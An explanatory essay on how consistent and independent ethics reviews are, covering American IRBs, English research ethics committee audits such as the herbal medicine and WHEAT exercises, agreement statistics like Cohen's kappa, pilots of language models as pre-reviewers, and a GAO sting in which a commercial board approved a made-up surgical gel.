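# How consistent and independent are ethics reviews of machine learning research?

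## Ethics review, agreement between reviewers and independence

In an ethics review, people outside a research team judge whether the team's work is ethically acceptable. Hospitals and universities have done this for about half a century, mostly for medical and psychological studies on people. Ethics review of machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, began much later. Today conference reviewers, company committees and outside organisations judge machine learning work on ethical or safety grounds.

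How far anyone should rely on those judgments depends on whether reviewers are consistent and independent. Reviewers ought to be consistent so that the decision on a project does not depend on who reads the application, and they ought to be independent of the people they judge. People use both words loosely, which causes confusion. Agreement among reviewers does not show that they are right, because a whole panel can be wrong. A reviewer who is independent of the researchers may still be influenced by other reviewers and copy a colleague's mistake.

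### What a research ethics committee does

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a panel that must approve a study on people before it starts. Its members read the study plan and the information sheet and consent form that participants will get, then discuss the study and give a verdict. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) reports that in England the verdict is favourable, unfavourable or, most commonly, provisional, meaning that the researchers must first address a list of concerns. England had 67 such committees at the time, all under one national authority. Each had up to eighteen members, including both experts and lay people, and met once a month for four hours to review about six studies, which allowed roughly forty minutes per study.

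American boards get their powers from federal regulations, published online as the eCFR. A board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one who has no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse, but it must give written reasons for a refusal. It can also halt a study that later goes wrong. University or hospital officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't allow one without its approval.

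These rules came out of scandals, above all the syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama, in which the US Public Health Service observed the course of untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men from 1932 to 1972. The CDC, the federal disease-control agency that ran the study in its later years, acknowledges in *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee* that the researchers did not collect informed consent and did not offer treatment, even once it was easily available. Written principles alone did not stop the study, which continued for eight years after doctors' associations from around the world adopted the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), on the ethics of medical research. It ended because Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee who had objected internally since 1966, took the story to the press. Congress then passed the National Research Act of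 1974, which required more stringent oversight of studies on people, according to Fikes in *Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment (1932-1972)*, and IRBs date from those years.

### Why most machine learning research never reaches one

The American regulations known as the Common Rule protect the people whom researchers study, but most machine learning researchers study algorithms. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), covers research on people that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that uses its own money to train a face recognition system on photographs from public web pages will therefore usually be outside the rule.

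Suppose a university team does the same work on a federal grant. A "human subject" is a living individual about whom the researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. The team never meets the people in the photographs, and a picture on a public page is hardly private. Even if it were identifiable private information, its reuse would be exempt because it is publicly available. Research on records that don't readily identify anyone is also exempt, provided the investigator doesn't try to contact or re-identify people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that boards such as the one at Stanford, their own university, do not consider a project about an algorithm to be research on human subjects. They conclude that most AI research falls outside the boards' remit. PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream”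 risks of research*, from a professional association for research oversight staff, gives similar reasons: companies own much of the data, and much of the rest is public or stripped of names.

Another obstacle, and the most important one for AI, is that the board is supposed to ignore the long-term effects of applying what a study finds. Even if it agrees to review the face recognition project, the obvious worry is that an authoritarian government will use the system to track down dissidents, which Bernstein and colleagues point out it could do with a perfectly unbiased one. But section 46.111(a)(2) of the regulations reads, "The IRB should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained", and gives the effect of research on public policy as an example. There is a case for this restriction, since a panel that knows about consent forms has no special skill in forecasting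 politics, and blocking studies for their likely conclusions would be censorship. But it stops the board from considering most of what people fear from AI research.

Ethics boards review some machine learning research, including experiments on volunteers. NIH, the US medical research agency, warns that some medical studies using only de-identified data may also need review under the separate rules of the Food and Drug Administration. It is less clear whether crowdworkers, who label data or write examples online for a fee, count as human subjects. ACM Queue's *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning Crowdworkers* describes a broad criterion under which they do whenever researchers interact with them to produce information that serves the study.

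An institutional review board (IRB) that finds a project outside its remit has not judged whether the project is ethical. Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) note in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* that the organisers of USENIX Security, a computer security conference, tell authors that IRB approval does not absolve them from considering ethics themselves.

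Three kinds of review partly fill the gap:

- Conference ethics review. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers judge each submission. A technical reviewer who sees an ethical problem puts an ethics flag on the paper, and the organisers pass it to ethics reviewers, whom they have recruited to judge only that side of it. Cranor and colleagues recommend a separate committee of this sort. Technical reviewers flag few papers.
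- Company review. Staff examine a colleague's research before publication, or a model before release. Microsoft has had a research ethics programme since 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals, and some AI companies have release committees that advise or decide on whether a model may go out.
- Outside evaluation, in which an organisation that is not part of the company tests its models or examines its safety practices.

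Conference review has the drawback of coming after the research is finished. To review projects earlier, Bernstein and colleagues set up a panel at Stanford that examines risks to society. Applicants to one large AI funding programme could not receive their money until they had completed its review. The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey felt it had influenced the design of their project. Unlike an IRB, the panel could only make recommendations, and the funding programme made the final decision.

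### Same verdict, different reasons

Trace and Kolstoe cite several earlier studies in which ethics committees were fairly consistent in their verdicts but much less consistent in their reasons for them. In one exercise they analysed, twenty English committees reviewed the same proposal, a trial of protective sleeping boxes for newborns who share a bed with their parents. Fifteen committees gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. Together they raised 87 different themes, only fourteen of which, including typos and formatting, came up in at least half the committees.

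Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by dividing the number of widely shared themes it raised by the total number of themes it raised. A committee that raised only shared concerns would score 1. The average was 0.35 in the sleeping-box exercise, and averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.35 across three such exercises. The score is rough because it depends on how finely the analysts split the themes. The committees in the sleeping-box exercise also knew it was an exercise and could not question the researchers. The finding still matters because a provisional verdict comes with a list of required changes, so two committees that both answer "provisional" may be asking for substantially different changes to the same study.

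### Consistency and correctness

Consistency is the degree to which different reviewers, or the same reviewers at different times, reach the same verdict on the same work, whether or not that verdict is right. The Tuskegee study is the standard example of reviewers who largely agreed but were wrong. In 1969, after Buxtun's complaints, a panel met to decide whether the study should continue. Only one participant argued for treating the surviving men, according to EBSCO's *Newspaper Breaks Story of Abuses in Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, and the majority concluded that treatment would not help them and that the study should go on.

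Researchers measure the consistency of ethics reviews far more often than their correctness. Statisticians call agreement between raters "reliability" and agreement with a known right answer "validity", and ethics has no known right answers to check reviews against. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* explains that counting the harms a board prevents would require a comparison group of participants exposed to research harms without any review, which no board should allow.

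*Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) argues that boards should use discretion, with safeguards, even though this produces inconsistent decisions. The article draws a parallel with criminal sentencing and argues that a fixed procedure would guarantee consistency but exclude many morally relevant factors that discretion lets boards consider. This is a fair defence of boards that treat different studies differently. It is weaker when several committees review the same application, because the facts of the study are then constant and the variation has to come from the committees or their local circumstances.

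### Measuring agreement when flags are rare

The share of cases on which two reviewers agree is a poor measure of consistency for ethics flags. Suppose reviewers A and B read the same 100 papers. Each flags 10, and 4 of those papers are flagged by both.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 84 = 88 papers. That sounds impressive until one asks how they would have done by flagging 10 papers each at random. Both would flag a given paper with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So chance alone gives agreement on 82 papers. The usual correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

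kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so A and B are a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If each had flagged half the papers and they had still agreed on the same 88, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.76.

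Raw agreement is a misleading measure of consistency because most papers are harmless, so reviewers can have a high agreement rate even if they disagree about the few doubtful ones. Two reviewers who never flagged anything would agree 100% of the time but miss every paper with a problem.

Kappa can be low when one category is rare, even if raters usually agree. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, describe a case in which two raters agree on 90% of items, but expected chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. In another of their cases, the raters agree on only 85% of items but use both categories about equally, and kappa rises to 0.70. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* objects to part of the problem, which is that the formula treats raters as if they were always guessing. Two experts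 who correctly recognize that nearly every case belongs in the same category get no credit for it. A low kappa on rare flags can therefore understate how well the reviewers did.

Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a different statistic, B, which stays closer to raw agreement when one category dominates. B seems unsuitable for ethics flags. In the invented example it is 0.86, which would reassure a conference organiser who ought to be worried. Shankar and Bangdiwala also describe an older remedy, which is to report agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. In the example, when one reviewer flags a paper, the other also flags it 40% of the time, and when one passes a paper, the other also passes it 93% of the time. These two figures show that the problem is low agreement on flags, and they should be reported with any kappa for a rare flag.

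Disagreements also give a minimum number of mistakes. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer, then whenever two reviewers disagree, one of them is wrong. A and B disagree on 12 papers, so between them they made at least 12 mistakes. They may have made more, because both could be wrong about some of the 88 papers they agree on.

### Two senses of independence

A reviewer is independent of the reviewed party when that party does not choose, pay, inform or dismiss the reviewer, or edit the review, in ways that could sway the verdict. The 1969 Tuskegee panel was not independent by this definition. According to a timeline from the Milbank Memorial Fund (2022), a health policy foundation, the director of the CDC convened the panel, and its participants were primarily CDC researchers, while a CDC division was leading the study.

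Reviewers' judgments are independent when the reviewers neither copy one another nor rely on the same evidence, so their errors are not shared. Suppose two reviewers each miss one serious problem in five. If they work separately and their errors are unrelated, they will both miss the same problem one time in twenty-five. If the second reads the first's report and agrees with it, the pair will miss one in five, and the second review will increase confidence without catching any more problems.

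Evaluators can be independent of an AI company without being independent of each other, and vice versa. Two evaluators with no ties to the company may both rely on the same faulty test and both pass a dangerous model. Reviewers who copy each other also raise kappa, a measure of agreement, so high agreement is evidence of good judgment only if the reviewers judged separately.

### How a reviewed party can sway a reviewer

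A conflict of interest is a stake of the reviewer, in money, career or loyalty, that one verdict would serve better than another. Reviewers can bring such stakes with them, as when a scientist judges a rival's work. The reviewed party can also create them, or get round the reviewer's judgment altogether, and it has six main channels for doing so:

- Appointment. Whoever picks the reviewers can pick sympathetic ones. This needs no bad faith, since people tend to think well of experts who share their assumptions.
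- Pay. A reviewer who depends on fees from the reviewed party has a reason to want the next contract.
- Information. Ethics committees work mainly from what the applicants write, and an evaluator may see only the version of a model that the company supplies. An honest reviewer with a partial file can give a wrong verdict in complete good faith.
- Deadlines. Three days of testing will usually turn up less than three weeks.
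- Editing. A company that can cut or delay a report controls what the public learns from it, however freely the reviewer reached the verdict.
- Dismissal. The reviewed party may never need to use this power. It is enough that the reviewer knows about it.

The independence of American IRBs is well protected in some respects and hardly at all in others. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review, except to supply information, and no official can overturn a refusal. But the Common Rule has no provision on who may dismiss a member, and it requires only one member from outside the institution, so a university can employ the other four members of a five-person board.

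## One study application judged by many hospital ethics committees

The simplest way to test whether ethics committees are consistent is to give several of them the same application and compare their decisions. Medical researchers have been doing this for decades, often unintentionally. A trial at forty hospitals used to need approval from forty committees, so the researchers could see how much the replies differed.

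By 2007 researchers had published 26 such comparisons from Europe and the United States. Only five described a study that some committees approved and others rejected, but in all 26 the committees asked for different clarifications and revisions, for example about consent, recruitment, risks or the science. Most of the articles are anecdotes from researchers who were trying to start a study. People are more likely to write up a frustrating experience than a smooth one, so committees probably disagree less often than these articles suggest.

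### Approval hospital by hospital

Green and colleagues (2006) wanted to run an observational study, with no experimental treatment, at 43 American veterans' hospitals. They designed it to qualify for expedited review, a quicker procedure for low-risk research. Robertson's *Variability in Local IRB Regulation* quotes their account. One hospital's board exempted the study from review, although it did not qualify for exemption. Ten boards granted expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected the study as too risky.

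How often these boards agreed depends on what counts as the verdict. The 43 boards form 903 pairs. If the verdict is the final answer, 861 pairs (95%) agree, assuming all but one board let the study go ahead. If the verdict is the board's decision on how to handle the study, only 510 pairs (56%) agree. The 95% matters to a researcher who just wants permission, but the 56% better shows whether boards see the same risks in the same study.

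Some of the boards' demands also look like mistakes. Twenty-three boards required sections in the consent form that did not apply to the study. Twelve asked for changes that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. This account comes from the applicants, who are not neutral, but if it is accurate, those twelve boards worked against the people they were supposed to protect. Getting the approvals took 4,680 hours of staff time. The median approval took 248 days, according to Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*.

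McWilliams and colleagues also sent a single study, on the genetics of cystic fibrosis, to 31 American boards. Robertson reports that the boards' estimates of the risk ranged from minimal to high. Seven boards gave the study expedited review and 24 gave it full review. The number of consent forms they required varied from one to four. Ten boards did not require the researchers to get the agreement of the children taking part, though others did.

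### Studies that no committee refused

Other multi-hospital studies received no refusals. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) followed a large observational study of brain injury through ethics review at 66 centres in 18 countries, and every centre eventually got approval.

The study received fewer separate judgments than the title suggests. In Denmark, Finland, France, Norway and Sweden, one central approval covered every hospital in the country, so the seven French centres contributed a single decision. The process also had no built-in way to end in disagreement, since boards with doubts sent questions and the researchers answered until the board was satisfied. Eight countries gave their first approval in one round, six needed two rounds and four needed three.

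Even so, the boards disagreed about what type of study it was. Boards in fourteen countries classed it as observational. French and Hungarian boards classed it as interventional, which normally means that researchers do something to the patient beyond ordinary care. Dutch boards chose "observational with diagnostic interventions", and the Serbian board chose both labels. Approval took one day in Serbia and Romania and 535 days at one British centre.

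Kästner and colleagues had an even easier time with two studies they sent to boards in Germany and Austria. One screened children for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and the other tested devices that remove blood clots from stroke patients. Nineteen boards received the first study and sixteen the second. No board objected to either, although researchers put the stroke study on hold before the sixteenth board had decided. Eleven of the nineteen boards asked for no changes to the screening study.

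The boards did not judge separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. In each study, the team got approval from the coordinating hospital's board before applying elsewhere. Two boards per study accepted an earlier decision without doing their own review. The coordinating boards had also done most of the correcting, asking for 19 changes to one study and 15 to the other, while later boards asked for ten at most. The later boards were therefore reading an improved application that another board had already approved, so near-unanimity was to be expected.

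### Eighteen applications and three committees

A single study sent to many committees may be unusually easy or hard to review. Angell, Sutton and colleagues avoided this problem in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* by using eighteen applications of different types. All three committees in one English health region reviewed each one between February 2004 and February 2005. For each application, one committee led the review, and the applicant received only that committee's letter. The other two received the application as an unlabelled dummy among their ordinary work, although members may sometimes have guessed that it was a dummy.

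The committees could give a favourable, provisional or unfavourable verdict, or rule an application outside their remit. All three gave the same verdict on eleven applications, provisional for ten and unfavourable for one. Only two committees agreed on another six. The remaining application, for a study that changed patients' care, was judged unfavourable by one committee, outside remit by another and provisional by the third.

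Each of the 18 applications gives three pairs of committees, and 39 of the 54 pairs agree (72%). Angell and colleagues counted the only favourable verdict as provisional, which raises the total to 41 pairs (76%). But because four in five verdicts were provisional, chance alone would produce agreement in about 66% of pairs. The resulting kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.286 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.73). Eighteen applications are too few to show where the true level of agreement lies between no better than chance and quite good.

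The three committees gave nine unfavourable verdicts across six applications. When one committee refused an application, each of the others refused it only 44% of the time. When one gave a provisional verdict, each of the others did so 86% of the time. One committee refused five applications and the other two refused two each, so an applicant had good reason to care which committee reviewed the application.

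*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) examines the issues raised in the 54 letters that the committees wrote about these applications. Informed consent came up most often, followed by scientific design and then the care and protection of participants. Twelve English committees that all reviewed the same trial later disagreed about consent.

### The herbal medicine exercise

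The Health Research Authority, which oversees the English committees, regularly audits them in exercises called Shared Ethical Debates, or ShEDs. Staff take a real application that has already been reviewed, get the researchers' permission, and send it to around twenty committees. Each committee discusses it at an ordinary meeting and returns its minutes. The verdicts have grown more consistent over the years, but the reasons in the minutes still vary widely.

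Trace and Kolstoe analysed the nineteenth exercise, in which fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. The trial had a conventional design. Patients would get the herbs or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors would know which. Nine committees gave a provisional opinion and six gave an unfavourable one.

The minutes contained 315 comments, which Trace and Kolstoe sorted into 130 themes. Eight were each raised by more than half the committees, and the most common, about the trial's objectives and outcomes, came up in fourteen of the fifteen sets of minutes. Most of the other themes concerned paperwork, including 37 about the participant information sheet.

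Some of the disagreement was about substance. Many committees doubted whether a placebo comparison makes sense for alternative medicine. Ten raised concerns about side effects or a worsening infection, although the researchers had tried to address these in their documents. Five wanted evidence of approval from the medicines regulator. Committees also interpreted the law differently, because the trial's duties under the Human Tissue Act depended on what counts as "storage" of a sample. The minutes do not show why six committees refused approval while nine others with similar concerns asked for changes.

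In the twentieth exercise, on sleeping boxes for newborns, the minutes do show why five committees refused the application. Their reasons were the safety of the box or the inclusion of vulnerable young mothers. Other committees considered these mothers a necessary part of the research.

### Twelve committees and the WHEAT trial

Committees in a ShED can't question the researchers, and because they know it is an exercise, they may try harder than usual or hurry on to the real applications. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) avoided both problems by submitting one application, with the authority's help, to twelve committees whose members did not know that anyone else was reviewing it.

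The application was for a real trial called WHEAT. Premature babies often need blood transfusions, and some doctors stop milk feeds for around twelve hours when giving one because they fear that feeding raises the risk of a serious gut disease. Others think stopping is more dangerous. Both practices are common, and the researchers wanted to compare them in about 4,500 babies, using a computer to assign them at random.

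They built four time-saving features into the plan and decided beforehand to defend them against any objection:

- The trial would take its data from existing electronic records.
- Parents would get an information sheet of only two pages.
- The sheet would mention that babies might benefit from being in a trial.
- Consent would be opt-out. Staff would explain the trial, and a baby would take part unless the parents said no.

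The authority invited 88 committees to take part in an exercise of this kind, and 27 agreed. The researchers selected twelve whose meetings they could attend, leaving out committees that shared a coordinator. In four cases the coordinator noticed the duplicate application anyway, and the authority told that person about the exercise in confidence. When committees sent questions, the researchers gave standardised answers so that all the committees had the same information.

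The committees largely agreed on three points, though on two of them only after corresponding with the researchers. None objected to the use of electronic records. Those that objected to the short information sheet dropped their objections after the researchers defended it. Ten committees objected to the passage about benefit, several because they thought it coercive, and those that corresponded with the researchers accepted a milder version.

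The twelve committees disagreed about opt-out consent. One refused outright, calling it "recruitment without consent", and two more refused after further correspondence. The other nine gave a favourable opinion, and several of them had no objection to opt-out consent. One of the nine first wrote that the opt-out option "does not seem to be ethical", but changed its mind after the researchers sent more evidence.

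The researchers pointed out that doctors already stop or continue feeds without asking parents, so the trial added a choice that parents did not otherwise have. They also argued that requiring active consent would skew the sample towards healthier babies. One of the committees that refused thought an opt-out process would suggest to parents that the trial carried no risk. Another reasoned that staff should ask parents for consent because they had an opportunity to do so.

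The trial later went ahead, and *The WHEAT pilot trial* describes a consent process in which parents could opt out. *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent process* reports that hospital staff instead asked parents for a spoken yes, partly out of habit and partly because the paperwork required an active record of consent. The twelve committees had disagreed about a procedure that staff did not follow as written. Even when a committee judges a plan correctly, its decision may have little effect on what happens on the ward.

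### The chance that two committees agree

The three English exercises can be compared by how often two participating committees, chosen at random, would give the same verdict. For the herbal medicine trial, nine committees gave one verdict and six gave the other. The nine form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 agreeing pairs and the six form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15, so 51 of the 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 possible pairs agree.

| Application | Verdicts | Agreeing pairs | Chance of agreement |
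|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51 of 105 | 49% |
| Sleeping boxes | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 115 of 190 | 61% |
| WHEAT | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 39 of 66 | 59% |

With two possible verdicts, these figures can't fall much below half. If the fifteen committees had split as evenly as possible, eight to seven, 49 pairs would still have agreed. The herbal medicine result of 51 is close to that minimum.

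The table shows how consistently English committees judge hard cases, where the choice of committee matters most. The herbal medicine trial was contentious, and Gale and colleagues deliberately put debatable features into WHEAT. Most applications are probably easier, so the 72% to 76% agreement that Angell and colleagues found across eighteen applications is a better guide to ordinary work, even though it comes from only three committees.

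The WHEAT figures also show that provisional verdicts can hide disagreement. After the first meetings, eleven committees wanted written responses and one had refused, so 55 of the 66 pairs agreed, or 83%. By the end, only 59% did. The committees already disagreed about consent, and the correspondence forced them to answer yes or no. The two ShEDs stopped at the first stage, so nobody knows what their final verdicts would have been. Trace and Kolstoe think the verdicts would probably have been different if the committees had been able to talk to the researchers, and they regard the lack of contact as a significant weakness of the exercises.

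Disagreement on this scale gives applicants a reason to try again after a refusal. Gale and colleagues advise researchers who get an unfavourable opinion to consider resubmitting to another committee with a fuller justification, which the authority's guidance allows. Three of the twelve committees considered the WHEAT plan unethical. If an applicant drew two of the twelve at random, and the first refusal did not influence the second committee, the chance that both would refuse would be 3/12 × 2/11, or about 5%. An applicant willing to apply twice would therefore get approval about 95% of the time.

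### The consistency score

Because verdicts are a coarse measure, Trace and Kolstoe also scored each committee on the share of its themes that were "top themes". They defined a top theme as one that more than half the committees discussed, but in practice they also included themes that exactly half discussed.

A WHEAT committee scored highest, at 0.60, with six top themes among the ten it raised. No other committee in the three exercises scored above 0.50. Two committees in the herbal medicine exercise scored lowest, at 0.14, with five top themes among the 35 that each raised. The average for the herbal medicine trial, 0.23, was significantly lower than those for the sleeping boxes (0.35) and WHEAT (0.32), probably because the subject was so contentious. It would therefore be unfair to compare a committee that reviewed the herbal medicine trial with one that reviewed the sleeping boxes.

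On average, between two thirds and three quarters of the themes a committee raised were ones that most other committees did not mention. This is striking given that a committee has about forty minutes per study. But the score is a poor target for improvement because a committee can score higher by raising fewer themes. In the sleeping-box exercise, one committee raised 43 themes, including thirteen of the fourteen top themes, and scored 0.30. Another raised only sixteen themes, missed half of the top themes, and scored 0.44. Most people would prefer the first committee. It would be useful to report the score alongside the share of top themes each committee found, which was 93% for the first and 50% for the second.

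A committee also scores lower if it spots a real danger that all the others missed. Trace and Kolstoe counted favourable, neutral and critical comments alike, so two committees can share a theme while holding opposite views on it. The score therefore measures whether committees discuss the same things, but it can't measure whether they are right to discuss them.

### Why committees differ

The experiments can rule out only some explanations for the disagreement. Everyone read the same application, so different facts were not the cause. Lack of contact with the researchers explains part of the spread in the ShEDs, where committees could not ask them to resolve doubts. An earlier study that Trace and Kolstoe cite found that researchers who attended the meeting were more likely to get a provisional opinion instead of an unfavourable one. But lack of contact can't be the whole explanation, because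 two of the three committees that refused WHEAT had met a member of the research team in person.

Personal taste probably accounts for many of the smaller demands. In the herbal medicine exercise, only 24 of the 130 themes came up in more than a third of the committees, and Trace and Kolstoe suspect that many of the other comments reflect the preferences of one committee or even one member. According to research on group decisions that they cite, the chair's style, the members' experience and the committee's culture can also affect the outcome. Nobody can test these ideas with the ShED data, because minutes do not record who spoke or what changed people's minds, so someone would have to observe the meetings.

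In the United States, local rules add to the variation. When Robertson, a law professor, moved to the University of Arizona, he learned that telling participants how much he proposed to pay them now counted as "undue influence", though his previous boards had approved it for years. On another question, he found that some universities forbid what others require. He blames the lack of detailed model rules that boards could follow by default. The staff who decide whether a study needs full review also come from different backgrounds, including nursing, law and the ministry.

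### Whether committees ought to agree

People who want committees to agree more argue mainly from fairness. Researchers with the same proposal should get the same answer, and they resent having to make changes for one committee that another would not have requested. Participants have a stronger claim to consistency. Flynn, Hahn and colleagues (2013), in *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States*, warn that when every hospital's board edits the consent form, patients in the same trial can be treated differently without ethical justification. In the cystic fibrosis study, for example, the rule about asking for a child's agreement should not depend on which hospital the child attends, whatever the right rule is.

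*Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* presents the main defence of inconsistency, comparing ethics review to criminal sentencing. It calls the choice between a fixed procedure and discretion the "decision-maker's dilemma" and favours discretion.

The comparison with sentencing also supports the other side. Judges need discretion because burglaries differ. But if twelve judges read the same file, and nine imposed a fine while three sent the burglar to prison, it would be hard to defend the difference by pointing to the facts of the case. In WHEAT, which came close to that experiment, every committee had the same documents and the same answers, but they still differed on whether a parent's silence can count as consent. Courts also limit the harm one eccentric judge can do by giving reasons in public and allowing appeals, whereas ethics committees mostly deliberate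 in private.

A better argument for variation is that populations differ. Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* gives the example of a study that might leave participants unable to do strenuous exercise. A board at a hospital for active soldiers could reasonably rate that risk higher than one at a hospital for the elderly. This can justify some of the differences among American boards, each of which is responsible for its own patients. It hardly justifies the English results, because the WHEAT committees were judging a single national trial in units across the country.

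The same article argues that disagreement between boards may be legitimate moral disagreement, from which everyone could learn. Disagreement over opt-out consent fits that description well. But boards can learn from each other only if they publish their reasons and respond to one another, which the article says they rarely do. Moral disagreement also doesn't excuse a consent form with irrelevant sections or a change that raises the risk to participants. A board can correct these errors without giving up any discretion.

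Some ethicists therefore propose that the authorities make sure committees apply the written rules consistently, but stay out of the deeper ethical questions. Trace and Kolstoe agree that applying the rules consistently is the easier part, but point out that new research keeps raising questions the rules do not cover. Gale and colleagues want a searchable collection of past decisions, and guidance on opt-out consent that is not a rigid rule from above. Precedents of this kind look like the best way out of the dilemma. A committee could still depart from an earlier decision, but it would have to know about it and explain why the new case is different.

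Even if the defenders of discretion are right, the more a decision depends on the values of the particular committee members, the less an outsider learns from the committee's approval.

### One board for every hospital

Governments and funders have mostly dealt with the problem by having a single board review each multi-hospital study. In Britain, a researcher applies to one committee for the whole National Health Service. The US National Institutes of Health announced in 2016 that it would require a single board for most multi-site studies it funds, and the revised Common Rule has a similar requirement.

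There is a strong practical case for central review, because 43 boards don't need to read the same observational study and patients at every hospital get the same protections. But central review isn't always quicker. In the brain injury study, centres that went through a central board waited a median of 138 days, against 50 days for those that needed only local approval. Much of the delay arose in countries that required a second, local review after the central one. Where one approval covered the whole country, the median was 98 days, still longer than for local review. The comparison is between different countries, so it can't show that centralisation itself caused the delay.

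Flynn and colleagues interviewed 25 people at six American research institutions that did not routinely use central boards. Some of the reasons they found for resisting central boards had little to do with ethics, such as losing the fees that companies pay for reviews. But institutions also worried that a single board might miss a problem that a second would catch. Flynn and colleagues suggest sending a standard application to both the outside board and the local one and comparing the results. They add that there is no agreed way to measure the quality of a review, so the comparison could show that the boards differ but not which did better.

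A single board also hides disagreement between committees without removing it. Suppose that a quarter of all committees would refuse WHEAT, as in the experiment. If each hospital's own committee decided, about a quarter of the hospitals would stay out and the trial would run at the rest. If one randomly chosen committee decides for every hospital, the trial has a one in four chance of not running anywhere in its present form and a three in four chance of running everywhere, including at hospitals whose own committees would have called it recruitment without consent.

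Under the old system, researchers received contradictory letters from different committees, so they could see that luck affected the outcome. With one board, they receive only one letter and have nothing to compare it with. Gale and colleagues say that Britain's single approval system largely hides the inconsistency, and they needed a special experiment to uncover it. Any country that moves to single-board review therefore has more need of exercises like the ShEDs, because ordinary research will no longer produce this evidence.

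### Language models as reviewers

A computer program that read every application would be an extreme case of single-board review. Researchers have begun to test language models on parts of the work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* compares three models from 2024 on the information sheets of six clinical trials. Each model answered 32 standard questions that tested whether it could spot departures from the Health Research Authority's standards, and two reviewers marked the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* describes a pilot in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o extracted the aims, design and risks of studies from Japanese research plans.

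Both test checking and summarising rather than ethical verdicts. Committees could well hand over those tasks, given how many of their comments concern typos and missing sentences. The ShED and WHEAT files would make a good test of ethical verdicts, because researchers already know how a dozen or more committees judged each application. They could measure how often a model's verdicts match the majority's and whether it finds the concerns that most committees shared. Opt-out consent would be the hardest part to score, since approving WHEAT would match the decisions of nine committees and conflict with those of three.

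## A made-up medical device sent to three commercial review boards

Many American studies now go to commercial review boards, which, unlike the hospital committees in the previous comparisons, depend on fees from those whose research they judge. The sponsor, the company or institution behind a study, pays the board and can take its next study elsewhere. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three of these boards with an application that none of them should have approved.

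The GAO calls such boards "independent" because they do not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research, but the reviewed party chooses and pays them. The GAO's category also includes any non-profit boards outside such organisations.

### The gel and the three verdicts

The investigators invented a surgical gel, a company to make it and a doctor to test it. After an operation, an assistant would pour up to a litre of the gel into a woman's abdomen, supposedly to help her heal. Kutz (2009), who led the investigation, says in his testimony to Congress, *Human Subjects Research*, that the gel matched several of the Food and Drug Administration's examples of "significant risk" devices. The application mentioned animal studies but included no results, and it identified only 2.5% of the gel's contents. The company's address was a mailbox, and the investigators had forged the doctor's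 CV and medical licence.

They picked three boards that seemed to require little initial paperwork, and told them by email that they were shopping for a board. Kutz's written testimony omits the boards' names, but the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), identifies them as Fox, Argus and Coast.

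Fox's manager did not send the application to the board because she wanted to save its members time. She worried that the gel could cause infection or sepsis. Fox also asked for the results of the animal studies, which did not exist. Argus's board voted unanimously to reject the study, and one member, who said he had fifteen years' experience there, called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Argus wanted to know who made the gel, where the operations would take place and who would take the tissue samples.

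Coast mainly wanted a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The investigators rewrote the form using medical information from the internet, and Coast's board approved the study by seven votes to none. The board wrote in its minutes that the gel was "probably very safe" and that no risk assessment was required.

The vote was unanimous, but at least one of the seven votes was not independent. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, the doctor who led the review told the other members that the plan looked fine. The chair later said that she had relied on his recommendation and had not read the full plan.

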